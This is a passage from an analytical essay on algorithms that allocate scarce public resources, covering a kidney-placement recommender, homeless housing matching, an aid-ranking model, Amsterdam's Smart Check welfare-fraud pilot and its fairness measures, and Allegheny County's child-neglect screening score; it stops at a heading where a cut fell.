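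Pollack and colleagues built a system, the Arbitrator, to recommend which kidneys should be offered out of sequence. They used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. The system estimates the chance that someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept a kidney. The researchers chose 100 because about 90 per cent of the kidneys that were eventually accepted had been accepted by that point. Of the kidneys still not accepted by then, 58 per cent were discarded, compared with 20 per cent of all kidneys.

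The system then compares two possible mistakes. Keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody in the first 100 places will take it has a cost of 1. Sending it out of sequence when somebody would have taken it has a cost of β, a number that the designers choose. If p is the chance of an early acceptance, then:

expected cost of keeping it in sequence = 1 − p

expected cost of sending it out = β × p

The expected losses from keeping a kidney in the sequence and from sending it out are equal when p, the chance of early acceptance, is 1 ÷ (1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5 for their main results, which puts the cut-off at two thirds. A kidney with a 60 per cent chance of early acceptance would leave the sequence, because the expected loss is 0.4 for keeping it in and 0.3 for sending it out. With β at 1, the expected loss from sending it out would be 0.6, so the kidney would stay.

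Medical records can't be used to determine what β should be, since it sets how much unfairness to accept in return for saving a kidney. Pollack and colleagues describe 0.5 as valuing a saved kidney at twice the benefit of keeping to the sequence. In practice, this setting favours bypassing people more than that description suggests, because it assigns the full penalty of 1 to every late kidney, including the roughly four in ten that nobody discarded. If those kidneys are no great loss, the setting allows more than three unnecessary bypasses to prevent one discard. The researchers suggest that studies of clinicians and procurement staff could help to set β, but patients on the waiting list have at least as good a claim to be asked.

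### How the rules decide or defer

The Arbitrator combines two sets of readable rules that software learned from the records. One is a decision tree, which sorts every kidney into exactly one group. The other is 80 rules selected from a random forest, a model made of many trees. A kidney may match several of these rules or none. For each rule, the researchers used a separate set of kidneys to calculate a 99 per cent confidence interval for the share that was accepted early. A rule produces a recommendation only if its whole interval lies on one side of the two-thirds cut-off.

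Many of the rules use the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which runs from 0 to 100 per cent, with lower scores for better kidneys. One rule covers kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5 per cent, heavy scarring and damaged blood vessels. Between 3 and 7 per cent of these were accepted early, so the rule is to offer them out of sequence. Another covers kidneys with a KDPI of 41.5 per cent or less, fairly normal creatinine (a waste product that builds up when kidneys work badly) and some scarring. The interval for these is 49 to 71 per cent, which includes the cut-off, so the tree makes no recommendation.

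If both sets of rules recommend the same action, or only one makes a recommendation, the Arbitrator adopts it. If neither makes a recommendation, or the two conflict, it defers the kidney for individual review. Pollack and colleagues tested this on 21,574 kidneys they had kept out of the training data.

| Result | Kidneys | Share | Correct against past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of rules agree | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
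| Only the tree recommends | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the forest rules recommend | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4% (by a second model) |

The first three rows make up the 93.5 per cent of placement decisions that the paper reports as resolved, meaning that the rules gave an answer. About one in seven of those answers came from a single set of rules that was right little more than half the time. A stricter version, which defers unless both sets agree, would send 20.6 per cent of kidneys to review. It had a lower average cost in the test, so the high rate of automation seems to have been achieved partly by accepting worse decisions.

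Pollack and colleagues used a second, more complex predictive model, instead of a human expert, to decide on the deferred kidneys. The test therefore shows that the system can identify cases where its rules are unclear, but not that people would decide those cases better or quickly enough. It also doesn't show whether staff would catch the errors among the cases the system resolved.

The paper's main estimate of the benefit is an upper limit, because a flagged kidney still needs someone to take it. The Arbitrator flagged 1,920 of the 2,738 discarded kidneys in the test that had a KDPI below 85 per cent. Pollack and colleagues calculate that a similar system could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. The system doesn't choose where a kidney should go next, which the researchers leave to future work.

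The paper's error rates imply that the Arbitrator, with the second model's help, would have sent about 8,000 of the 21,574 kidneys (37 per cent) out of sequence. About 2,400 of these had been accepted within the first 100 places on the list. In the original data, only about 10 per cent of kidneys came from donors with a recorded out-of-sequence placement, and the researchers removed these before training. At this setting, a tool meant for exceptional cases would routinely send kidneys out of sequence. A higher β would send fewer out of sequence, but it would also save fewer kidneys.

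### Why past decisions are a poor guide

The model learned from records of which kidneys surgeons accepted, and surgeons can be wrong to refuse a kidney. One learned rule covers good kidneys (a KDPI of 43.5 per cent or less) with very high creatinine, from donors whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. Between 16 and 53 per cent of these were accepted early, so the rule is to offer them out of sequence. But high creatinine can come from a recent injury, and recent studies of selected transplants suggest that such kidneys often last as well as others. The rule is therefore based on refusals that may no longer be justified.

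Practice also changes over time. From 2016 to 2019, 72 per cent of kidneys were accepted early, but from 2023 to 2025 only 58 per cent were. The test kidneys came from the same years as the training data, so the results don't show how well the rules would work in later years. One of the published rules can't be used for new kidneys because it applies only to those recovered up to 2019.

Pollack and colleagues tried to catch outdated rules by comparing them with the clinical literature. They gave 113 rules to an AI agent based on GPT-6, which chose 18 research papers and two other documents and wrote its own criteria for judging the rules. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. All eight had sent kidneys out of sequence. Six involved creatinine and possible recent injury, and the other two a threshold for scarring.

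Rules that people can read have a real advantage, because checking 113 rules is much less work than checking 21,574 kidneys. But the agent's audit is weak evidence. The researchers had told the agent to prioritise rules about creatinine, so it is unsurprising that most of its proposed reversals were about creatinine. It wrote individual reasons for those eight rules and a few others, then judged the rest in groups. No clinician has yet checked its conclusions. If a hospital accepted them, 19 per cent of kidneys would need a person's decision, about three times the original 6.5 per cent.

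Reversing a rule could even do harm. Suppose the new studies are right and a kidney with high creatinine is perfectly good. The Arbitrator now keeps it in sequence, but surgeons who haven't changed their minds go on refusing it until it is too late to transplant. The old rule was wrong about the kidney's quality, but it fitted how surgeons behave. Pollack and colleagues recognise this problem when they say that one such reversal depends on clinicians changing what they accept. Until then, showing surgeons the studies would probably help more than reversing the rule.

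### What housing policymakers would delegate

Los Angeles has over 75,000 homeless people and about 22,000 permanent housing units, most of them occupied. Caseworkers use a 35-question survey that scores a person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. The city used to rank people for housing by this score, although the survey's designers never meant it for matching people to homes. After finding that White clients tended to score higher than others, the local homeless services authority began using the score only to help determine eligibility.

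For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 policymakers who influence how the authority sets priorities. The researchers showed them an AI system that assigns each person to one of three queues: permanent housing with support, short-term rental help, or services only. The system uses past records to estimate which kind of help would get each person out of homelessness.

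The policymakers were most willing to delegate paperwork. They wanted a tool to work out which homes a client qualified for, since some are only for veterans, young adults or people with a particular diagnosis. One suggested alerts for missing forms. Others wanted AI to make the data easier to use, or to fill in survey answers from records that staff could verify.

Most wanted a person to keep matching people with homes, with AI as one more source of advice. The database might record two people the same way, as having a disability and a chronic illness, when one has a prosthetic leg and asthma and the other has schizophrenia and serious lung disease. A caseworker may also know that a shared shelter would remind someone of jail. When one part of the city runs out of homes, staff have to beg other areas for some of theirs, and one policymaker pointed out that AI can't do this.

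Some of the evidence also counts against human matching. One policymaker said that when a politician calls about a particular client, staff have to house that person whatever their score. Others said that some clients did better because they had a good caseworker, and that people had exaggerated survey answers to get a higher score. A published rule would make the politician's request harder to grant quietly. But an AI system trained on the old records would learn from those favours and exaggerations, and several policymakers already distrusted the data. The records often show that a person moved into a home but not whether they stayed, which is the outcome the AI is supposed to predict.

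They also disagreed about what the system should aim for, including whether racial groups should receive housing at equal rates or leave homelessness at equal rates. Some thought clients deserved to know their place in the queue, while others feared that a ten-year estimate would make people give up on the authority.

By the end, all but one of the 13 participants saw some possible benefit in AI matching. This is modest evidence of support, because an AI specialist conducted the interviews and showed participants favourable projections, and two of the study's authors had helped develop the system. Only about two of the 13 had been homeless. Johnston and colleagues call for more work with people who have experienced homelessness, since the system would affect them most.

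### A queue that rejects nobody

Some designers try to divide the work between AI and people with a fixed rule. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a model for humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone on its own. People set the weights, can veto a recommendation, and can ask for the reasons behind it.

Some way of ranking people is clearly necessary, as humanitarian aid from the main donor countries fell by 35.8 per cent in 2025, according to preliminary figures that Nowak cites. Existing methods miss many of the people they are meant to reach. A programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households missed 53 per cent of those eligible in its rural evaluation. The model performed poorly, but slightly better than the government's alternatives at the time, which chose whole areas and would have missed 55 to 67 per cent.

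AllotNet is designed to learn its weights from an online study in which people choose between recipients of aid when the budget can't cover everyone. It describes each choice by seven ethical criteria and learns eight sets of weights to avoid averaging away disagreements between cultures. It also measures how much people favour their own group, and operators can switch off that part of the model.

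A separate part of the system plans the spending. For each household it considers up to 81 packages, which vary in size, duration, frequency of payment and whether the aid is cash, vouchers or food. It predicts how much need each package would meet, weights this by the criteria, and divides by the cost. It then funds the packages with the best value per dollar until the money runs out.

This calculation puts large families at a disadvantage, as Nowak acknowledges. Suppose two households, one with two adults and the other with eight, each lack half of what they need. Closing the gap earns the same score for both, because the criteria measure the proportion of need that is unmet, not the number of people. Helping the larger household costs roughly three times as much, so it provides about a third of the value per dollar and the household ranks much lower. Multiplying the score by the number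 of people would favor the larger household instead, since its score would be four times as high at roughly three times the cost. An aid agency has to decide whether to count households or people, and the answer is hard to find in a formula for value per dollar.

The promise never to reject anyone gives less protection than it suggests when money is limited. If 5,000 households are in the queue and the budget covers 1,000, the 4,000 ranked lowest get nothing unless a person moves them up. A reviewer who starts at the top and stops when the money is gone may never open the large family's file. The same thing happens to proposals that miss the shortlist in participatory budgeting. For the rule to protect people, reviewers would have to read a sample of files from below the cut-off and record why those households got nothing.

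The published test can't show whether the system works for real households. Nowak created a synthetic population with known preferences, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover the preferences. The model passed all 16 checks, though Nowak says two were weaker than their titles suggest. This was a sensible first test, because real people's true preferences aren't known and so can't be used to check the model's answers. But the synthetic people chose largely by adding up weighted criteria, as the model assumes, and real people may not. The effects of aid were also simulated. Nowak has not trained the model on real data, and is withholding the names of the seven criteria until 2030 so that they don't influence participants. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the criteria are the right ones.

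### What ranking cannot fix

Better scores may change who comes first, but most people will still go without if there is very little to allocate. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* compares two ways to share a small supply. Strict ranking helps everyone in the top group before anyone in the next, while weighted shares give each group a fixed part of the supply.

The paper applies both rules to shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024, with families ahead of single adults. Refugees were more likely than other people to be in families, so putting families first also favoured refugees, although neither rule mentioned them. If the city could house only 5 per cent of the shelter population, or 468 people, strict ranking would house 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of everyone else. An official might consider a gap of about one percentage point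 acceptable. For someone in the shelter who is not a refugee, the same gap means that refugees are 26 per cent more likely to get housing.

Giving families 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent would cut that relative gap to 13 per cent. It would also give about 140 places to single adults while some families were still waiting, so city officials who think families need housing more would have a reason to object. The 70/30 split is arbitrary and the paper models only one round of allocation, so its figures illustrate the problem rather than predict results in any city. Under either method, about 8,900 people would get no housing.

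A lottery would avoid some of these problems, and it may be a good way to choose between people with nearly equal scores, like the two patients on 0.48 and 0.47. It would be much harder to defend if one person would die within a week and the other could safely wait a year.

AI may help more people if it increases the supply or uses it better. The system that Johnston and colleagues showed to policymakers was projected to get about 300 more people out of homelessness with the same resources, a gain of 2 per cent, if staff followed every recommendation. An alert about a missing form could help more simply, by reducing the time a home stands empty. The possible gain is larger for kidneys, because thousands go unused each year. If procurement organisations could place even a tenth of the 3,700 kidneys that Pollack and colleagues hoped to flag, about 370 more people would get a transplant. Changing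 the weights alone could not achieve that increase.

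## Looking for disparities in Amsterdam's welfare checks

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. In the childcare benefits affair, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Compensation was still under way in July 2026, when the state secretary wrote in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that it was moving towards completion. Amsterdam began designing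 its own algorithm for welfare checks in 2019, and wanted to prove that a city could use one fairly.

### How Smart Check selected applications

Unlike the kidney and housing systems, which ranked people for something they wanted, Amsterdam's Smart Check selected welfare applicants for investigation. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant badly needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

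The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first reading so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of those it investigated. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, because people who receive too much have to repay the excess.

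The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, one employee would check whether an application flagged by the model really deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. Amsterdam's tests concerned the flags, so they don't show whether reviewers like these reduce a model's disparities.

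Smart Check's designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Leaving out such data does not guarantee equal treatment. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives the example of a school that removes nationality from its admissions model but still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because the model can infer similar information from their postcodes. The city had to compare Smart Check's results across groups to find out whether it treated them differently.

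### Four measures of disparity

Two hypothetical groups have 1,000 applicants each. Group A has 100 faulty applications and Group B has 200. In both groups, the model flags half of the faulty applications, and half of its flags are right. It therefore flags 100 people in A, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 people in B, 100 of them wrongly.

| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
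| Share flagged (statistical parity) | Flags ÷ all applicants | 10% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 50% | 50% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 5% | 10% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ applicants with sound applications | 5.6% | 12.5% |

The model has the same false discovery rate for both groups. But among applicants who filled in the form correctly, those in Group B are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in Group A, because the model wrongly flags 100 of 800 in B and 50 of 900 in A.

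The gap follows from the difference in how many applications are faulty:

false positive rate = (faulty ÷ sound applications) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × share of faulty applications found

For A this is 100/900 × 1 × 0.5, or 5.6 per cent, and for B it is 200/800 × 1 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To bring B down to 5.6 per cent, the city could make the model flag fewer applications there, but it would then find only about 44 of the 200 faulty ones. Or the city could somehow find a better model for B, one that still caught 100 faulty applications with only 44 wrong flags. Then 31 per cent of the flags in B would be wrong, compared with 50 per cent in A, and people in A could complain that flags against them were less reliable.

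Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the main published analysis of Smart Check, slightly overstates the tradeoff when it argues that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once. But if the groups differ in the share of applications that are faulty, an imperfect model can't flag the same share of faulty applications in each group, flag the same share of sound ones, and have the same share of its flags be wrong, all at once.

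Software can calculate all four measures quickly, but it can't choose between them, because different measures matter to different people. The false positive rate matters most to an applicant who has done nothing wrong. The false discovery rate matters to someone already under investigation, who wants to know that flags are equally reliable for every group. A community that feels watched may care about the share of people flagged, whether or not the flags are right.

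Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city only has to check the people it flagged, while the rate requires an estimate of how many of the others had sound applications. But the false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications were faulty, so it can understate the risk to those whose applications were sound.

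### The first tests

The city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

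Lighthouse Reports calculated all four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the four measures in the table show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but an official who looked only at the false discovery rate could have reported a bias against Dutch applicants. The city's choice of measure also mattered. The table's figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. If the city had cut the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7 per cent, making the groups equal by its own measure, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34 per cent of non-Dutch applicants with sound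 applications, compared with 26 per cent of Dutch ones.

Outsiders can rarely check such figures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still few independent evaluations of the AI systems that governments use. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, the city ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists had to trust the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the overall picture.

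### Reweighting the training data

To correct the disparity, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. A case with double weight counts as if it appeared twice. The city gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and faulty applications in the data the model learned from.

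This worked by the city's chosen measure, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Flags had already been correct more often for non-Dutch applicants, so requiring stronger evidence to flag them would tend to widen that difference.

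Before the correction, full-time parents with sound applications were already more likely than non-parents to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased the difference. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole would not protect subgroups such as migrant women. A model might wrongly flag 20 per cent of migrant women and of non-migrant men, but 10 per cent of migrant men and of non-migrant women. If the four groups were the same size, the rate would be 15 per cent for women, men, migrants and non-migrants. An audit that checked gender and migration separately would find no disparity, although migrant women were twice as likely as migrant men to be wrongly flagged. The totals that Amsterdam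 gave Lighthouse Reports covered one characteristic at a time, so they can't rule this out. Checking every combination would help, but the groups soon become too small to measure reliably.

### The live pilot

The city piloted the reweighted model on real applications in 2023, starting in April according to the city and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

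The disparities reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and people with Dutch nationality more often than those without it. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations mostly increased, but were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

Investigations increased because the training data led the model to overestimate risk. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. If exactly half of the training cases had been faulty and 7 per cent of live applications were, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being faulty. Lighthouse Reports considers this part of the failure easy to fix by raising the threshold for investigation.

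The reversal of the disparities is harder to explain, and the pilot was small for measuring them. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, women would be wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If wrong flags were twice as common, chance would be a much less likely explanation. In its account of the project, the City of Amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which seems reasonable for a pilot of this size. The City also says that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' less favourable finding is more convincing because Lighthouse published the totals behind it, although the two may have used different baselines.

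Two of the demands that followed the childcare benefits affair were a ban on black-box algorithms and a compulsory public register (Amnesty International, 2023). Amsterdam's Smart Check already met both, because the model was explainable and the city had registered it. Explainability helps staff see why the model flagged a particular person, but only comparing outcomes showed that it was wrongly flagging some groups more often than others.

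### Comparison with the caseworkers

Unusually, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias before the pilot. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. The original model had the opposite disparities, and the reweighted model used in the pilot had the same disparities as the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

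These results weaken any argument for relying on caseworkers that assumes they treat everyone alike. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending it also meant choosing to return to a process with its own bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

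A good reason for caution about Smart Check is that it had not proved more accurate than the caseworkers, so there was little benefit to weigh against the risk. A weaker reason is that a model repeats the same mistake in every similar case, while caseworkers differ, and an applicant may get a fairer hearing from a colleague. The handbook similarly warns that models used on a large scale can amplify existing prejudice. But Smart Check would have screened the same applications as the caseworkers, whose mistakes had also added up to disparities. Whichever reason is used, those disparities gave the city grounds to address the caseworkers' bias too. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

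### The clients' council and the decision to stop

The people most likely to face an investigation had opposed the project early on. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised Amsterdam on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 but could not persuade its members, even after two more meetings. In March 2022, before the first bias tests had finished, the council advised the city to stop the project.

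It had three main objections. Treating age and similar characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory. Processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate, since only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. And the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The second objection needs qualifying, because an application can be faulty without being fraudulent, and caseworkers were already reading everyone's file to find the same few cases. But a low rate of fraud is a problem for any screening system. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent. A model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest would produce 97 wrong flags, about four for every fraud it found.

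The council's advice led the city to use fewer variables than it had planned and to drop age, but it did not change the decision to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and thought its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but the earlier scandal was real, and the members were questioning whether the city should build the system at all, when the city wanted advice on how to improve it. Elected councillors had even less influence at this stage. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

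In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that showed enormous bias. De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Councillors agreed with the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

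Stopping the project was defensible by the city's own standard. The city had said beforehand that the model must be fairer and more accurate than caseworkers. The pilot had not shown that it was either, and someone with the authority to end the project did so. But this did not address the council's broader objection, because a model with equal error rates could have passed the city's test and still used personal data in a way that recipients thought unjustified.

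### Auditing what the model predicts

All of these measures compare a model's flags with a record of the right answer, which may be wrong. The best-known example is a health-risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that the score used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

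An audit could easily have missed this disparity. If two equally ill patients cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year, a model that predicts both figures correctly will still give the second patient a lower score. The disparity appears only when someone compares the scores with a measure of health. Using cost to measure need determined who counted as needy, as using emergency call-outs would in the repair fund.

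Smart Check had a similar weakness. It learned to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that depended partly on the judgement of the staff who had handled past cases. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. In the original model's figures, 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications were counted as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. Some of that difference may be real. But if staff had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's apparently correct flags were also mistakes, and the disparity was larger than the tests showed. Equalising the false positive share would then have left part of the disparity in place.

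Checking a random sample of applications would give the city better records, because suspicion would not affect which applications were chosen. Dienst Toeslagen, the national benefits agency, describes random samples as the foundation of its supervision. However, if 7 per cent of applications were faulty, 500 random checks would find about 35 of them and put about 465 people with sound applications through an investigation. Random selection also would not remove bias from the investigators' own judgements, unless they worked without seeing details such as nationality.

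The larger question is whether the city should have predicted faults at all. The handbook asks designers whether the way they formulate a problem reflects their values. If the aim was to keep people out of debt, the model could have predicted which applicants were likely to receive too much and be unable to repay it. Staff could then have offered those applicants help with the form. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could also have disparities, but someone it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

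### What claimants will accept in return for speed

Amsterdam's council of recipients was small, and its members had volunteered to represent others. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a related question, whether they would accept more wrongful refusals of benefits in return for faster decisions.

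In the first study, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, compared a public servant who took eight weeks with an AI program. The program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly refused 5 to 30 per cent more people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the second study, 1,462 people in the UK made similar choices. About half of them received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. In the third, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs.

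On average, the Americans in the first study would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to save a week, and the British would accept 5. The difference is largely because a week was a quarter of the four-week wait the British started from, but only an eighth of the Americans' eight-week wait. In all three studies, people would accept about 0.2 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each 1 per cent cut in waiting time.

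Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. Their ratings were 5.9 points lower in the first study and 5.7 points lower in the second. In the third study, claimants gave accuracy slightly less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed only about half as much weight, which suggests that their reluctance did not come from greater worry about mistakes. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, though the study did not identify what these are.

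Some participants were asked to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first study and 4.2 in the second, even though the British participants earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. British claimants misjudged non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, but American claimants misjudged it by 4.8 points. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew someone on Universal Credit, did not guess measurably better.

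These differences are consistent but small. When the AI was neither faster nor less accurate than a public servant, the British ratings had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between the groups. Many claimants must therefore have been more favourable to AI than the typical non-claimant. The choices were also hypothetical and concerned wrongful refusals, not investigations. Telling British participants that a claimant could appeal to a person did not significantly change their preferences, so a city should not assume that offering an appeal will make people accept more mistakes.

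### Whose preferences set the threshold

A threshold like Smart Check's 0.56 implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, much as β did for kidneys. If the score is the chance that an application is faulty, then 0.56 treats a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed fault (0.56 ÷ 0.44). Someone who thought it three times as bad would set the threshold at 0.75. If a score of 0.56 really meant about a 9 per cent chance of a fault during the pilot, the city was acting as though a missed fault were ten times as bad as a needless investigation, a ratio that nobody in Amsterdam seems to have argued for.

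If a city used an opinion poll to settle the matter, the result would mostly reflect people who will never face an investigation. If claimants made up a fifth of the sample, average ratings of 50 for non-claimants and 44 for claimants would give an overall average of 48.8. That figure would be accurate for the public but nearly five points too high for claimants. Asking officials or sympathetic residents to imagine a claimant's position would not reliably correct this, because non-claimants did badly at that task even when paid.

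Claimants should not set the threshold alone, however, because other residents pay for the benefits and have a fair interest in who receives them. Checks can also help claimants as well as burden them, since a mistake that nobody catches can leave them in debt to the city. The study supports asking claimants directly and reporting their answers separately, so that an average dominated by the larger group doesn't hide them. Amsterdam could have shown claimants how many needless home visits each threshold would cause for every debt it prevented, asked which they preferred, and given their answers to the elected councillors before the pilot began.

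## Whether human reviewers correct a score in Allegheny County

Amsterdam intended an employee to check every application that Smart Check flagged, but it never measured how many mistakes such a check would catch. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has much better evidence. Its staff have used a risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and the county has let outside researchers study the results. The county is allocating its investigators' limited time. An investigation can bring a family help, but it can also harm the family and may end with a court removing a child, so it matters both when staff investigate a family they should have left alone and when they fail to investigate one they should have.

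### From a phone call to an investigation

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, as the statute defines it. Most reports concern neglect, and staff can choose whether to investigate those. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) counted 79,725 such reports between 2010 and 2019, of which staff investigated 44 per cent. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how they use it.

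1. A call screener hears the allegation, for example from a teacher who thinks a child is going hungry, and looks up the family's records.
2. The screener assesses the danger and recommends for or against an investigation.
3. Only then does the screener run the tool. It is a predictive model that uses county records, such as earlier child welfare cases and time in jail, to produce a score from 1 to 20.
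4. A supervisor reads the report and the score, and makes the decision.

The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the report received from either model. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

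A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could refuse it by documenting the reasons. Later versions of the tool predict only removal from home. They replace the number with a high-risk notice for most families scoring above 17, and with a low-risk notice for some low-scoring families without young children. Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to go against the high-risk notice but not the low-risk one, so it is easier to add an investigation than to drop one.

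The county still presents the tool as part of its screening on an undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The latest version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe dates from 2019. The county says on the page that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model predicts removal from home, which also depends on decisions by investigators and judges. A family that the county watches closely could therefore score higher than an equally dangerous one it watches less closely.

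### When the scores were wrong

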